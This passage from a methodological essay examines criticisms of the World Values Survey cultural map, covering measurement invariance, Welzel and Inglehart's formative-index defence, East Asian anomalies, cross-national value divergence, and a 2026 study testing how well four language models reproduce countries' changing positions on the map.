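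He nevertheless considers these countries' averages meaningful, because acceptance of homosexuality really is low there and his model allows for the different loading. This argument is sensible, but it is close to the one Welzel uses to defend the whole index. If an unusual pattern of answers in Pakistan can reflect a real feature of Pakistani culture, so may some of the patterns in autonomy and voice. The two cases differ mostly in degree, since the choice items correlate with one another nearly everywhere and the autonomy and voice items often do not.

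Sokolov recommends choice as the best available indicator of value differences connected with modernization. The map cannot easily use this result, because homosexuality is on the horizontal axis, abortion is on the vertical one, and divorce is not among the ten questions. The two items it includes are among those that compare best across cultures, but each is averaged with four that lack the same evidence of comparability. A country that becomes more permissive about sexual matters in general moves diagonally. With the simplified loadings from the Karsenia example, a rise of one standard deviation on both items moves a country up and to the right by a total of about three-quarters of a map unit, even if nothing else changes. Someone reading the two axes separately would conclude that the society had become both more secular and more self-expressive, when only one attitude had changed.

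### Errors that averaging leaves in place

Averaging a country's answers removes a lot of error, and Sokolov's equation shows which errors it leaves. For person $i$, item $j$ and country $g$,

$$y_{ijg} = \eta_{ijg} + u_{jg} + \varepsilon_{ijg}$$

Here $\eta$ is the person's true opinion on the item, and $\varepsilon$ is individual error, such as a misheard question or a careless answer. Individual errors are positive for some people and negative for others, so their average in a sample of 1,000 is about one thirty-second the size of a typical error. The term $u$ is an error shared by everyone in the country. The national average is therefore roughly the true average plus $u$, and interviewing ten times as many people would not reduce $u$.

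Such an error can come from a poor translation, the sampling method, the way interviewers conduct the survey, or a national habit of answering. Suppose two countries are equally favourable toward something, and the true average in both is 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 4. If people in one country prefer the ends of the scale and people in the other avoid them, the observed averages could approach 4 and 3, a gap of a third of the scale. Sokolov presents this as an extreme illustration and notes that average response styles often differ little between countries.

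The errors can also make items seem more closely related than they are. If a national habit raises the answers to two questions together, the averages for those questions will correlate across countries even when the opinions don't. For two items with equal variances, and errors unrelated to the true opinions,

$$r_{\text{observed}} = (1 - s)\, r_{\text{true}} + s\, r_u$$

where $s$ is the share of the variance between countries that comes from country-level error, and $r_u$ is the correlation between the two items' errors.

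In a simulation, Sokolov showed that such errors could raise a correlation from 0.25 to 0.55. The errors were extreme relative to the true differences between countries, although he describes the conditions as quite realistic. He assigned simulated people to 100 countries at random, so the countries' true averages had a standard deviation of only about 0.032, compared with 0.04 for the added errors. Error therefore made up about 62 percent of the variance between countries. Real countries differ far more than this, as their answers about God show. With errors a quarter as large, about 9 percent of the variance, Sokolov found that the correlation rose by only a fifth.

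Sokolov's results from real data are a better guide to the size of the problem. Across 58 countries, the correlation between the choice component and people's willingness to fight for their country was −0.50 with simple averages and −0.44 after correction for measurement error. The correlation between choice and a measure of effective democracy fell from 0.81 to 0.70 after the same correction. Simple averages made the relationships look 13 to 15 percent stronger. Sokolov suspects that measurement error affects the other components more, and that it may explain their correlations at least as much as real associations do. That is possible, but he could not test it, because without configural invariance there is no common model for correcting the scores.

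Sokolov (2021), in the talk *Comparability of Formative Measures in Cross-National Surveys*, adds that country-level error can weaken a correlation as well as inflate it. Error unrelated to the outcome weakens the correlation by adding noise to the scores. Error inflates the correlation only if it is itself related to the outcome, for example if people in poorer countries are more inclined to agree with statements. In the same talk, national differences in the tendency to agree accounted for 26 percent of the variance between countries on a WVS question about whether democracy means rule by religious authorities, and 20 percent on a question about rule by the army. Religiosity accounted for 53 percent on the first question and political repression for 64 percent on the second. These shares may overlap, since each comes from a separate regression. Response habits are too large to ignore but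 seem to matter less than substantive differences between countries.

### The defence: a sum of different parts

Welzel and Inglehart (2016), in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, reply that the critics apply the wrong standard. Invariance tests assume a reflective measure, in which an underlying trait causes the answers, so the answers should correlate. Welzel and Inglehart say emancipative values are a formative measure, a score that researchers define as the sum of chosen parts. In *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, Bratt (2025) gives the example of a survey that adds up the alcohol people drink in beer, wine and spirits. The total is correct whether or not beer drinkers also drink wine.

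They also argue that culture exists mainly at the level of societies. The choice and voice components correlate at only 0.22 across individuals but at 0.62 across countries. In their view, random error hides the pattern in individual answers and averaging reveals it, so a weak pattern among individuals does not count against a strong one among countries.

Welzel and Inglehart say the scores should be judged by whether they predict other things. Their value measures account for 60 to 80 percent of the differences between about 100 countries in economic development, cultural heritage and the performance of institutions. They doubt that meaningless scores could do this.

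Welzel calls the underlying principle *compositional substitutability*. In a reply that Rudnev (2016) published as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, he explains that two societies can reach similar totals through very different combinations of answers. He argues that if the same total still produces the same outcomes, one combination can substitute for the other, and the measure is equivalent in the sense that matters.

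The table illustrates this with four invented countries and an index of only two components. The last two columns show two ways the components could affect democracy.

| Country | Autonomy | Choice | Index (average) | Democracy if both components count equally | Democracy if only choice counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| Q | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.3 |
| R | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.7 |
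| S | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.9 |

Q values autonomy more and R values choice more, but they have the same index score. If both components count equally, Q and R also have the same level of democracy, and Welzel's principle holds.

A further argument concerns arithmetic. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, which first appeared in 2021, trace much of the apparent non-invariance to the limits of the answer scales. When a country's average is close to the end of a scale, there is little room for answers to vary, and so little room for them to correlate. Suppose that 5 percent of a country's people accept homosexuality and 50 percent accept divorce. Even if everyone in the first group also belongs to the second, the correlation between the two answers is only

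$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.50}{0.95 \times 0.50}} = 0.23$$

If half the people in a country accept what each of two questions asks about, the correlation between their answers could reach 1. The questions could therefore fail the test even if both populations understood them in exactly the same way. *Against the Mainstream* (Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert, 2023) concludes that when countries' averages differ widely, a failed test doesn't prove that people understand the questions differently.

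### What the replies leave standing

The arithmetic is correct, but it explains less than Welzel and his colleagues suggest. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, point out that some factor models are designed for ordered answer categories. These models estimate how the opinions behind the answers are related, and so can recover strong relationships even when most answers are near one end of the scale. Sokolov used this kind of estimator when he compared the ten zones, so the limits of the scales are unlikely to account for the whole configural failure.

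In his later test of the choice items, he did treat the answers as continuous and normally distributed, although in most countries they bunch at 1 or at a few points on the scale. This bunching, as well as religion, might explain Pakistan's near-zero loading for homosexuality. But a limited scale can only shrink a correlation, not turn a positive relationship into a negative one.

The appeal to the level of societies also fits poorly with Inglehart and Welzel's own theory, in which prosperity leads to democracy because it changes what individual people want and do. Sokolov argues that such a theory needs values that researchers can compare between individuals in different countries. The objection is fair for claims about causes. It matters less for a map that only describes national averages, although those averages still contain the country-level error.

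Welzel and Inglehart also report that the components correlate more strongly with one another in more technologically advanced societies, which they see as a sign of modernization. Sokolov suggests a simpler explanation, that surveys produce more reliable answers there. On the usual measure of internal consistency, even the most developed countries score below about 0.65, short of the common minimum of 0.70. If Sokolov is right, the least certain scores are those of poorer countries, which the map places farthest from the language models.

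Whether the index is really formative is harder to settle. Sokolov imagines a future survey that omits one of the four components. Researchers would probably keep using the other three and expect much the same results. If so, they are treating the components as interchangeable signs of one trait, as in a reflective measure. But they might also be using an incomplete sum, just as someone who lacked figures for spirits might estimate alcohol consumption from beer and wine without believing in an underlying trait. In his 2021 talk, Sokolov is more open to formative measures and accepts that they can be legitimate if researchers check how much their conclusions depend on measurement error.

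The formative defence fits the map less well than it fits the emancipative index. Welzel chose the index's four components in advance and weighted them equally, whereas the map's weights come from the correlations between items. If those correlations differ from country to country, there is less reason to use the same weights everywhere. One could still defend the weights as a convention, but no longer with the usual argument that the two axes emerge from the data.

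Prediction is the strongest part of the defence, but an index can predict democracy well even when its components cannot replace one another. If only choice affects democracy in the invented countries, Q and R have the same index score but democracy levels of 0.3 and 0.7, so Welzel's principle fails for this pair. Yet across all four countries, the correlation between the index and democracy is 0.89, so the index still explains 80 percent of the variance, the top of the range that Welzel and Inglehart report. A direct test of whether the components can replace one another would compare countries with similar index scores but different mixtures of components.

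Sokolov's data on effective democracy look somewhat like this second case. The full index correlates with effective democracy at 0.83, choice alone at 0.81, equality at 0.73, and voice and autonomy at about 0.57 each. Choice and equality together explain 66 percent of the variance, compared with 69 percent for the full index. Once either is in the model, voice adds nothing detectable, though autonomy retains a small effect. This is only one outcome in 60 countries, and Sokolov notes that in Welzel's own results the full index predicts every outcome better than any single component. Sokolov's data still suggest that some components contribute much more than others, which a sum with equal weights hides.

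A composite can even hide a component whose effect is opposite to that of the others. In another of Sokolov's simulations, two traits raised an outcome and a third lowered it, but all three were positively correlated. The sum of their indicators still predicted the outcome well and in the expected direction.

Meuleman and colleagues' more basic objection is that testing whether a score predicts democracy across countries already assumes the countries' scores are comparable. If a habit of agreeing with traditional statements were more common in poor countries, it would lower their scores and strengthen the correlation with wealth, so the bias would look like evidence of validity. Fischer and colleagues (2023), whose comment Bratt summarizes, also use examples to show that relying on theoretically expected relationships can leave bias undetected. They take a milder position on factor analysis,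 which they consider crucial but not the only tool.

This objection shows that prediction cannot replace tests of comparability, but it does not show that the observed predictions come mostly from bias. The limited evidence suggests that they do not. For the choice items, simple country averages correlated with Sokolov's corrected averages at 0.91 to 0.94 in three of the four waves he compared, and at 0.82 in the fourth. Bratt made a similar comparison for social and political trust, using almost 547,000 respondents from 39 European countries, and found that simple country averages were practically indistinguishable from scores adjusted for non-invariance. However, Europe is a fairly easy case, and Bratt warns that simple averages make the results look more precise than they are.

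A broad comparison, such as Sweden with Jordan, therefore seems safe, because the difference is much larger than any plausible error. Small differences are less reliable, especially between countries from different zones. Bratt also found that passing an invariance test does not guarantee that a measure is equivalent, so the question would remain open even if the map's axes had passed.

### East Asia as a test case

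East Asia is a good place to test these arguments because it is rich, well surveyed and far from the West on the map. Eduard Bomhoff and Mary Man-Li Gu (2012) used WVS data from a dozen Asian societies to examine the self-expression index, the basis of the horizontal axis. Rudnev's *Welzel and critics* reproduces the abstracts of the exchange that followed.

Bomhoff and Gu accept that tolerance, trust and post-materialism form a reasonable index on average worldwide. In the West, people with conservative views about work and family tend to be less trusting and more suspicious of democracy. In East Asia, many people with such views are trusting and post-materialist. This held for all six of their measures of trust. Bomhoff and Gu conclude that combining tolerance, trust and post-materialism into one score makes little sense in East Asia. They also did not find the shift toward these attitudes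 there that was visible in many other countries.

In *The Myth of Asian Exceptionalism*, Welzel (2012) answers that a proper analysis of the same surveys reverses their conclusion. He argues that education and knowledge strengthen emancipative values in Asia as they do in the West, and that these values strengthen the demand for liberal democracy. According to Rudnev, Welzel recommended replacing the older index with the emancipative one and showed that its loadings were roughly similar across ten culture zones. Rudnev considers this evidence of configural invariance at most, and thinks it odd to defend a formative measure with a factor analysis.

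In their rejoinder, Bomhoff and Gu report that acceptance of homosexuality in East Asia correlates with the other components of the self-expression index in the opposite direction from the rest of the world. They also report that conservative views on homosexuality there do not reduce people's aspirations for democracy. The reversed sign matters more than a weak correlation would, because the limits of the answer scale cannot explain it. It is also awkward for a formative measure, since a higher score on this item tends to go with lower scores on the other items in the sum.

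Sokolov's loadings help locate the source of the anomaly. In the Sinic East, acceptance of homosexuality goes with acceptance of divorce and abortion, much as it does elsewhere. Choice and voice both load positively on the overall index there in all four waves he analysed, and the product of their loadings implies a correlation between them of 0.26 to 0.42. Since voice includes the two post-materialist aims, East Asians who accept homosexuality do not seem, on the whole, to be less post-materialist. A reversal would then have to come mainly from trust, happiness or petitions, or from a different selection of countries.

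Welzel's reply is therefore reasonably convincing for emancipative values, whose measurement problems are no worse in East Asia than in other zones. It does not defend the older index, because the measure he used in his reply has no trust question. Bomhoff and Gu's objection about trust still applies to the map, where trust remains one of the five items on the horizontal axis.

Horizontal positions are therefore ambiguous. Suppose one society scores one standard deviation above average on trust and one below on acceptance of homosexuality, while another has the reverse combination, and the two agree on everything else. If the two questions have equal loadings, both societies have the same coordinates. Rudnev raises the same problem for the emancipative index when he asks how valuing independence can compensate for a lack of tolerance. Cultural alignment scores inherit this ambiguity. A language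 model whose answers show acceptance of homosexuality but distrust of strangers could have the same coordinates as a country whose people answer the opposite way, and the distance of zero would count as perfect alignment.

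## Whether societies move as the theory predicts

Broad comparisons, such as Sweden with Jordan, are reliable enough to show that rich countries differ from poor ones today. But the map can be read as a path that societies follow only if poor countries come to resemble rich ones as they grow richer. Testing this separate claim requires repeated surveys of the same countries.

### Reading history sideways

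In *Reading History Sideways*, the sociologist Arland Thornton (2005) describes what can go wrong when scholars study social change without repeated surveys. From the eighteenth century to the middle of the twentieth, European and American scholars assumed that all societies pass through the same stages. If that were true, one could study supposedly less advanced societies elsewhere to learn how Western societies had once lived. Thornton calls this "reading history sideways" because it treats differences between places as differences between times.

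His main example is the history of the family. According to the University of Michigan's *Family Myths*, many people believe that everyone in pre-industrial northwestern Europe married young, to partners their parents had picked. Historical research has found small nuclear families there as early as the 1300s, along with weak parental control over adolescents and couples who married for love. Much of the supposed change from the traditional to the modern family never happened, at least not when it was supposed to.

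The same mistake is easy to make with survey data. Here are three invented countries, with income per person in thousands of dollars:

| Country | Income, 1990 | Income, 2020 | Self-expression, 1990 | Self-expression, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | −1.0 | −0.9 |
| B | 20 | 30 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| C | 30 | 40 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

In both 1990 and 2020, an extra $10,000 of income goes with one more unit of self-expression, and the correlation across countries is perfect. By 2020, A's income had risen to B's 1990 level, but A had moved only a tenth of the way to B's 1990 position on self-expression. The 1990 pattern would have predicted that it moved all the way. Most of the difference between these countries therefore comes from something other than income. A second cross-section wouldn't reveal this, because it would show the same perfect correlation as the first.

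Inglehart and Welzel also use the West European cohorts described earlier, which record actual change over 36 years, but only in six countries that were already fairly rich. For most of the lower left of the map, their case depends much more on comparing countries.

In a 2001 address, part of which SOCI 210's *Developmental idealism* reproduces, Thornton also argued that scholars' ideas about development became a powerful cause of family change in their own right. This complicates any test of the theory. A country might move toward Sweden on the cultural map because its teachers and officials had learned that this is what modern countries do, even if nobody there felt any safer. The change would be real, but it would not confirm the theory's account of why values change.

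### Rising almost everywhere, and spreading apart

Some of the evidence supports the predicted movement. *Cultures and Persons*, a review of research on national culture, cites analyses in which emancipative values rose over time in almost all the nations sampled, fastest in knowledge economies and slowest in traditional ones. Secular values also rose more slowly in less developed nations. The review describes a test by Welzel across 49 nations, in which wealth predicted later increases in emancipative values and these values predicted later increases in wealth.

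That test comes closer to the theory's claim than any cross-section does. However, many countries had no data for the earlier waves, and Welzel filled some of the gaps by extending each country's later rate of change backwards. This assumes that the change was steady, which is part of what needs to be tested.

Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, found that countries have become less alike in their values, which may seem surprising if values are rising nearly everywhere. They used 40 questions included in every WVS wave from 1981 to 2022, with answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries. For each question, they put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged them by country, and measured the standard deviation of those averages in each wave. A rising standard deviation means that countries are moving apart.

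The spread between countries' answers rose for 27 of the 40 questions. Between the first wave and the last, it increased by 141 percent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94 percent on prostitution, 61 percent on euthanasia, and 42 percent on the importance of obedience in children. Countries diverged more on questions that were more closely related to emancipative values (a correlation of 0.54). For secular values, the correlation was 0.19, too weak to distinguish from zero.

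Australia and Pakistan, for example, moved in opposite directions. Between each country's first and latest WVS surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39 to 18 percent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 percent in Pakistan. More often, one group of countries moved while another changed little. On the seven most divergent questions, average support for the emancipative answer rose in Europe, Oceania and the Americas, and was stable in Asia and Africa.

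A changing list of participating countries could produce a false divergence. Jackson and Medvedev therefore repeated the analysis with 33 countries that had data for the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. Those countries were further apart in their values in the 2000s than in the 1990s, with no detectable change after that. Divergence also slowed over time in the full data.

This is bad news for the older idea that globalization makes everyone alike. It is less clearly bad for Inglehart and Welzel, who expect secure societies to change first. Suppose each country eventually moves from a low position to a high one, a distance $g$ away, and a share $p$ of countries has done so. The standard deviation across countries is then

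$$g\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

which is $0.3g$ when a tenth of the countries have moved, $0.5g$ when half have, and $0.3g$ again when nine tenths have. Divergence that slows and levels off is what one would see about halfway through a change that everyone will complete. It is also what one would see if half the world had moved and the other half never will. The spread alone can't separate the two, and what matters is whether countries that became rich later are following.

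Jackson and Medvedev compare Canada and Hong Kong, which both had a GDP per person of about $25,000 in 2000 and about $50,000 in 2020. Over that period, average acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half. They suggest that rising wealth has led Western countries to adopt emancipative values but has not had the same effect on most others, though they say the causal question needs more research.

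The Hong Kong figures give mixed support to that suggestion. Acceptance there rose by about half of its starting value, as it did in Canada. Hong Kong moved in the predicted direction but remained well behind a country with the same income, which fits a theory in which both wealth and heritage matter.

Their regional result is also weaker evidence against the theory than it seems. Richer countries had more distinctive values in Europe, but not in Asia or Africa. However, "distinctive" here means far from the world median in either direction, so an Asian country that started below the median and became more tolerant as it grew richer would at first become less distinctive. The flat averages for Asia are better evidence against the theory, because much of Asia has grown richer since 1981.

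Neighbouring countries have become more alike. Jackson and Medvedev estimated how strongly several kinds of similarity between countries go with similar values, on a scale comparable to a correlation. Similar wealth had the strongest association throughout, at 0.46 in the first wave and 0.59 in the seventh. The association for geographic closeness rose from 0.16 to 0.35. The claim about differences between rich and poor countries is therefore well supported, but these data give little support to the forecast that all societies are converging on the same values.

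### Russia, China and the United States

A critic can also look for large countries that grew richer without changing their values. Brym (2016), in *After Postmaterialism*, starts from a lecture that Inglehart gave in St Petersburg in 2012. When Inglehart showed the map, a man in the audience asked where Russia was. Inglehart answered that Russia was a special case because the collapse of communism had made life less secure. He also predicted that China, after years of fast growth, would in the long run begin to approach Sweden.

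Brym examined answers to the original post-materialism question in surveys from 1989 to 2014. The share of post-materialists fell by more than 8 percentage points in the United States, to 17 percent, and by more than 10 points in China, to 3 percent. In Russia it stayed at around 2 percent. The American and Chinese shares fell most steeply during periods of economic growth.

He concludes that growth cannot be the main influence, and proposes two others that can outweigh it: rivalry between great powers, and rising inequality. He also cites a Chinese survey from 2006 in which people in rich provinces were no more inclined to self-expression than people in poor ones. (This is itself a cross-section. If comparing places at one moment is weak evidence for the theory, it is weak evidence against it too.)

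Inglehart (2016), in a comment also called *After Postmaterialism*, replies that he never made the claim Brym refutes. His theory predicts a reversal where security declines. It ties values to the *level* of security in people's youth, not to recent growth, so change takes decades. Most Chinese adults grew up near subsistence, and at least 30 million people had starved after the Great Leap Forward, so the theory predicts few post-materialists in China.

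Inglehart is right about Russia's economy. Brym writes that GDP per person rose 999 percent between 1999 and 2013, and 103 percent in real terms between 2006 and 2012. In the constant-dollar World Bank series that Inglehart prints, it rose about 98 percent over the longer period and 19 percent over the shorter one. By 2015 the average Russian income was only 10 percent above its 1989 level. Inglehart adds that Russians had lived through rising crime, falling male life expectancy, the loss of an empire and the collapse of a belief system.

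Inglehart agrees with Brym that inequality and international tension have made Americans feel less secure, and he sees no conflict between this and his theory.

The time lag is a fair defence of the theory, because generational replacement is too slow for two or three survey waves to test it well. If adults live for about sixty years after reaching adulthood, about 1.7 percent of the adult population is replaced each year, or about 40 percent in 25 years. Even if the share of post-materialists were 20 percentage points higher among the newcomers than among the people they replaced, the national share would rise by only about 8 points over those 25 years.

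But if values lag behind growth, a few years of growth should leave them roughly where they were, and China's post-materialists became much scarcer. Inglehart's theory does allow for short-term effects, which are supposed to follow current security, but by that reasoning growth should have raised their share slightly. The best explanation is probably inflation, which had the same effect in Western Europe. Chinese consumer prices rose by about 24 percent in 1994 alone. The theory already includes this mechanism, so this explanation would make the fall consistent with it. However, part of the fall may reflect the survey question, which mentions prices, more than Chinese values.

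After this reply, the theory can't be tested by looking at national averages and asking afterwards what went wrong. In the reply, security includes income, welfare institutions, violence, disease, inequality, military threats and a sense of purpose. At least one of these is getting worse in almost any country at almost any time, so a defender of the theory can almost always find something to explain a fall, and can attribute a missing rise to the time lag.

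The theory makes predictions about cohorts that could prove false, provided that researchers fix the measure of security in advance. Russians who grew up during the collapse of the 1990s should be less post-materialist than those who grew up in the more stable 1970s, the reverse of the West European age pattern. Chinese people born since about 1990 should be much more post-materialist than their grandparents and should remain so as they age. If incomes, public services and safety had all improved for a generation but its values had not changed, that would count against Inglehart's theory. Chen and colleagues (2021) report in *Is a silent revolution in the making in China* that specialists disagree about whether the shift has begun in China or whether the country is a "deviant case".

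Inglehart also points to a worldwide correlation of about 0.65 between GDP per person in 1995 and post-materialist values in later surveys. Russia, China and the United States all fit this pattern. But this is a difference between rich and poor countries, so Brym could accept it and still doubt that China's values will move toward Sweden's.

### Whether values bring democracy

According to the theory, changing values also lead to democratic institutions. In *The Role of Ordinary People in Democratization*, Welzel and Inglehart accept that bargaining between elites was central when representative democracy first emerged. But they argue that *effective* democracy, in which rights work in practice and not only on paper, depends increasingly on the resources and values of ordinary people.

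Countries with strong self-expression values are mostly democracies, but the values may not be the cause. In Protestant Europe, for instance, some older feature of the region's history may have produced both. To investigate the cause, Inglehart and Welzel related values in the early 1990s to democracy several years later in their 2005 book, controlling for wealth and earlier democratic experience. They concluded that the influence runs mainly from values to institutions.

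The political scientists Sirianne Dahlum and Carl Henrik Knutsen re-examined this in *Democracy by Demand?* (2017). They used panel models, which follow the same countries over time. A simple version for country $i$ in year $t$ is

$$D_{it} = \alpha_i + \beta V_{i,t-k} + \gamma X_{i,t-k} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

where $D$ is the level of democracy, $V$ is the strength of self-expression values some years earlier, and $X$ stands for other influences such as income. The important term is $\alpha_i$, called a *country fixed effect*. It gives every country its own baseline and so absorbs everything about the country that does not change, including its religious and colonial past. The coefficient $\beta$ then depends only on whether a country becomes more democratic after its own values have changed.

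In the invented countries A, B and C, this method would ignore the large differences between countries and use only the small changes within each. Dahlum and Knutsen also tried to account for the possibility that democracy influences values, and for the non-random selection of countries in the WVS. After these adjustments, they found no robust evidence that self-expression values raise the level of democracy or make a transition to it more likely.

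Welzel, Inglehart and Stefan Kruse replied in *Pitfalls in the Study of Democratization* (2017) that values change slowly and continuously, whereas regimes tend to change rarely and suddenly. An autocracy can last for decades while the demand for freedom grows, then fall within months. In most years demand rises a little and institutions stay the same, so a model that correlates yearly changes in the two will find almost nothing, even if rising demand eventually brings the regime down. They think researchers should ask whether regimes shift in the direction that closes the gap between the freedom people demand and the freedom institutions supply.

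Dahlum and Knutsen answered in *What Counts as Evidence?* that comparisons between countries can't rule out lasting differences between them as an explanation, whereas fixed effects remove those differences, and that a claim about what causes change needs evidence of change over time.

Each side has identified a real weakness in the other's evidence. Fixed effects rule out many false explanations, but they discard most of the information, because values differ far more between countries than within one country over twenty years. Suppose values have a variance of 1 between countries and 0.05 over time within a country, and each survey adds error with a variance of 0.03. Measurement error then shrinks an estimate based on differences between countries by about 3 percent, and one based on changes within countries by 38 percent. With so few survey waves as well, a modest effect could easily go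 undetected.

This makes the null result weak evidence that values have *no* effect, but it doesn't show that they have one, and the burden of proof is on those who make the causal claim. The idea of accumulating demand is at least testable in principle. If it is right, then among equally rich autocracies, those whose people want the most freedom should democratize first. However, few autocracies have the long survey records needed for this test.

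### Forty countries over two decades

*Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, a 2026 study by Yalda Daryani, Miranda Bogen and Madeleine Daepp, shows directly how countries have moved on the map. The data served as a benchmark for language models, but they are useful on their own. They cover the 40 countries that took part in the seventh wave of the WVS and at least two of the three waves before it, from roughly 1999 to 2023. Fourteen countries have four positions each and the other 26 have three.

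Their coordinates are averages of standardized answers and are smaller than those in the published map, which are stretched. Most countries lie within 0.7 units of zero on each axis, and the average distance from the centre is 0.40 units.

To describe the shape of a path, Daryani and colleagues divide the distance between its first and last points by the total distance travelled:

$$\text{straightness} = \frac{\text{distance from start to end}}{\text{sum of all steps}}$$

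A country that moves 0.3 units to the right and then 0.2 back ends up 0.1 units from where it started after travelling 0.5, so its straightness is 0.1 / 0.5, or 0.2. A country that never turns has a straightness of 1. Because each position is estimated from a sample, every path was recalculated 2,000 times with resampled respondents, and a country received a label only if nearly all the results agreed.

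| Path | Rule | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Directional (10) | Straightness clearly above 0.7 | Brazil, Canada, Germany, Kyrgyzstan, Netherlands, Romania, Serbia, Taiwan, Thailand, Turkey |
| Reversing (6) | Straightness clearly below 0.5, plus two further checks | India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea, Zimbabwe |
| Stable (4) | Less than 0.13 units of movement per decade | Colombia, Cyprus, Philippines, Russia |
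| Ambiguous (20) | None of the above | Including China, Egypt, Nigeria and the United States |

To count as a reversal, a country's path also had to turn sharply and show a similar bend in Welzel's separate indices of secular and emancipative values. Vietnam's path on those indices was almost perfectly straight, so it was moved to the ambiguous group.

Nearly every country ended up closer to the secular and self-expression poles than it began. That is a point in the theory's favour, and one that no cross-section could have supplied. But only a quarter of the countries got there by a clearly straight path. (The label "directional" refers to straightness alone, so it would fit a country that marched steadily toward the lower left.)

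The counts depend on the cut-offs. With a cut-off of 0.16 units per decade instead of 0.13, at least twelve countries would count as stable, including Brazil, Serbia and the Netherlands. The ambiguous countries are not evidence against the theory, because the shape of a short path is often impossible to determine from three surveys of one or two thousand people each.

Inglehart attributes backward movement to insecurity, which is plausible for Zimbabwe. But Japan and South Korea, among the safest and richest societies on the list, both reversed sharply on the survival versus self-expression axis, where security should matter most. Daryani and colleagues do not test what caused the reversals, and Japan only just met the rule for one. Still, these two countries would be better cases than Russia for testing whether insecurity predicts reversal.

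### Four language models asked about the past

Daryani and colleagues put the same ten questions to Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus. They asked for each distribution of answers ten times and averaged the results. One version of the prompt named no country, another named only the country, and a third named the country and the year of a particular survey.

When given only a country's name, the models estimated its latest position fairly accurately, with an average error between 0.15 and 0.24 units. Placing every country at the centre would give an error of about 0.40, so these models did better than that baseline, whereas the older GPT results did not show whether those models did. The average error by country ranged from 0.09 for Iran to 0.40 for Thailand. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were also among the five countries with the largest errors.

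| Model | Distance from latest position | Share of real movement, ten directional countries | Timing signal | Reversals reproduced (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.153 | 56% | +0.123 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.177 | 45% | +0.085 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.193 | 58% | +0.049 (not distinguishable from zero) | 2 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.238 | 68% | +0.003 (not distinguishable from zero) | 0 |

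When the prompts named the years, the models moved most countries in broadly the right direction. The angle between a country's real movement and the movement the model produced was below 90 degrees for 83 to 92 percent of countries, and below 45 degrees for 50 to 69 percent.

The distances were less accurate. For the ten directional countries, the typical model movement was about half to two thirds of the real one. For the four stable countries, the median model movement was 0.113 to 0.170 units, larger than the real figure of 0.097. Some of this contrast would appear even with a perfect model, because countries whose movement is overestimated through sampling error are more likely to be classified as directional, and those whose movement is underestimated as stable. Daryani and colleagues treat the result for stable countries as merely descriptive, since there are only four.

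They also report that the models' answers about a country are several years out of date. With no year in the prompt, the survey closest to a model's answer was on average 4.5 years (Gemini) to 7 years (Claude) older than the latest one. But there are no later surveys for an answer to match, so any error in placement makes the lag look longer. Picking one of each country's surveys at random would give an average lag of about 1.2 waves, and the models' lags were between 0.67 and 0.97. The models' answers therefore lean somewhat toward recent data, and are less out of date than the phrase "seven years behind" suggests.

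The *permutation test* checks whether a model gets the timing of a country's changes right. It is needed because nearly all the countries drifted the same way, so a model could score well on direction by moving everything up and to the right. Suppose a country first moved straight to the right and later straight up. A model that moves it diagonally both times is 45 degrees off at each step, so its agreement score is 0.71 (the cosine of the angle) even when the two steps are swapped. A model that moves the country mostly right and then mostly up, at 20 and 70 degrees above horizontal, scores 0.94 in the correct order and 0.34 when the steps are swapped.

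The *timing signal* is a model's score in the correct order minus its average score after shuffling. It is about zero for a model that captures only the general direction. Gemini's signal was clearly positive and Claude's was barely positive. GPT's was also positive among the 14 countries with four surveys, which can be shuffled in more ways. After Daryani and colleagues dropped the nine countries with missing questions, only Gemini's signal remained. Qwen never showed a timing signal, although it moved the directional countries further than any other model did.

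The reversals were the hardest test, with 24 cases across six countries and four models. Daryani and colleagues counted a case as a success if the model's path turned by at least 120 degrees at the right survey and covered at least half the real distance. Four passed: Japan for Claude and GPT, Indonesia for GPT, and Jordan for Gemini.

Seven of the 24 had a sharp enough turn, regardless of distance. That is about what chance would produce, since steps in random directions would turn by 120 degrees or more a third of the time, or eight times in 24. Claude's result for Zimbabwe turned by 150 degrees at the right moment but covered only 19 percent of the real distance. This could weakly reflect what happened there, or it could be small random changes around a nearly fixed position, which also produce sharp turns.

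### A general trend or a weak record of dates

The models may be applying a rule of thumb close to modernization theory, giving more secular and self-expressive answers for later years. That would explain why they get the broad direction right but miss reversals, capture timing only weakly and show too much movement in stable countries. Qwen fits this explanation best. It moved countries a long way with no timing signal, and its largest turn at any real reversal was 99 degrees.

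Alternatively, the models may hold much information about each country but little about which year it belongs to. A prompt about 2001 would then draw on material from several decades, and the answer would fall near the country's average. This also explains the weak timing and the missed reversals, and explains more naturally why the models fell so far short on the directional paths. It gives no particular reason for stable countries to drift, but the evidence for that drift comes from four countries that the researchers picked because they had moved so little.

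The permutation test cannot distinguish between these explanations. It shuffles steps among periods *within* a country, so a model could have information that Germany changed a lot and Colombia hardly at all, but no information about when, and still score zero. Gemini's timing signal does show that at least one model has some dated information about particular countries. Both explanations can also be true of the same model. Most of the 40 countries did drift toward the upper right, so a model with an accurate record of each would also show a general trend.

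Daryani and colleagues note that a model may contain historical information that naming a year in the prompt fails to bring out. Naming the latest survey year made almost no difference to accuracy, but that is a weak check because a prompt without a year already produces a fairly recent picture.

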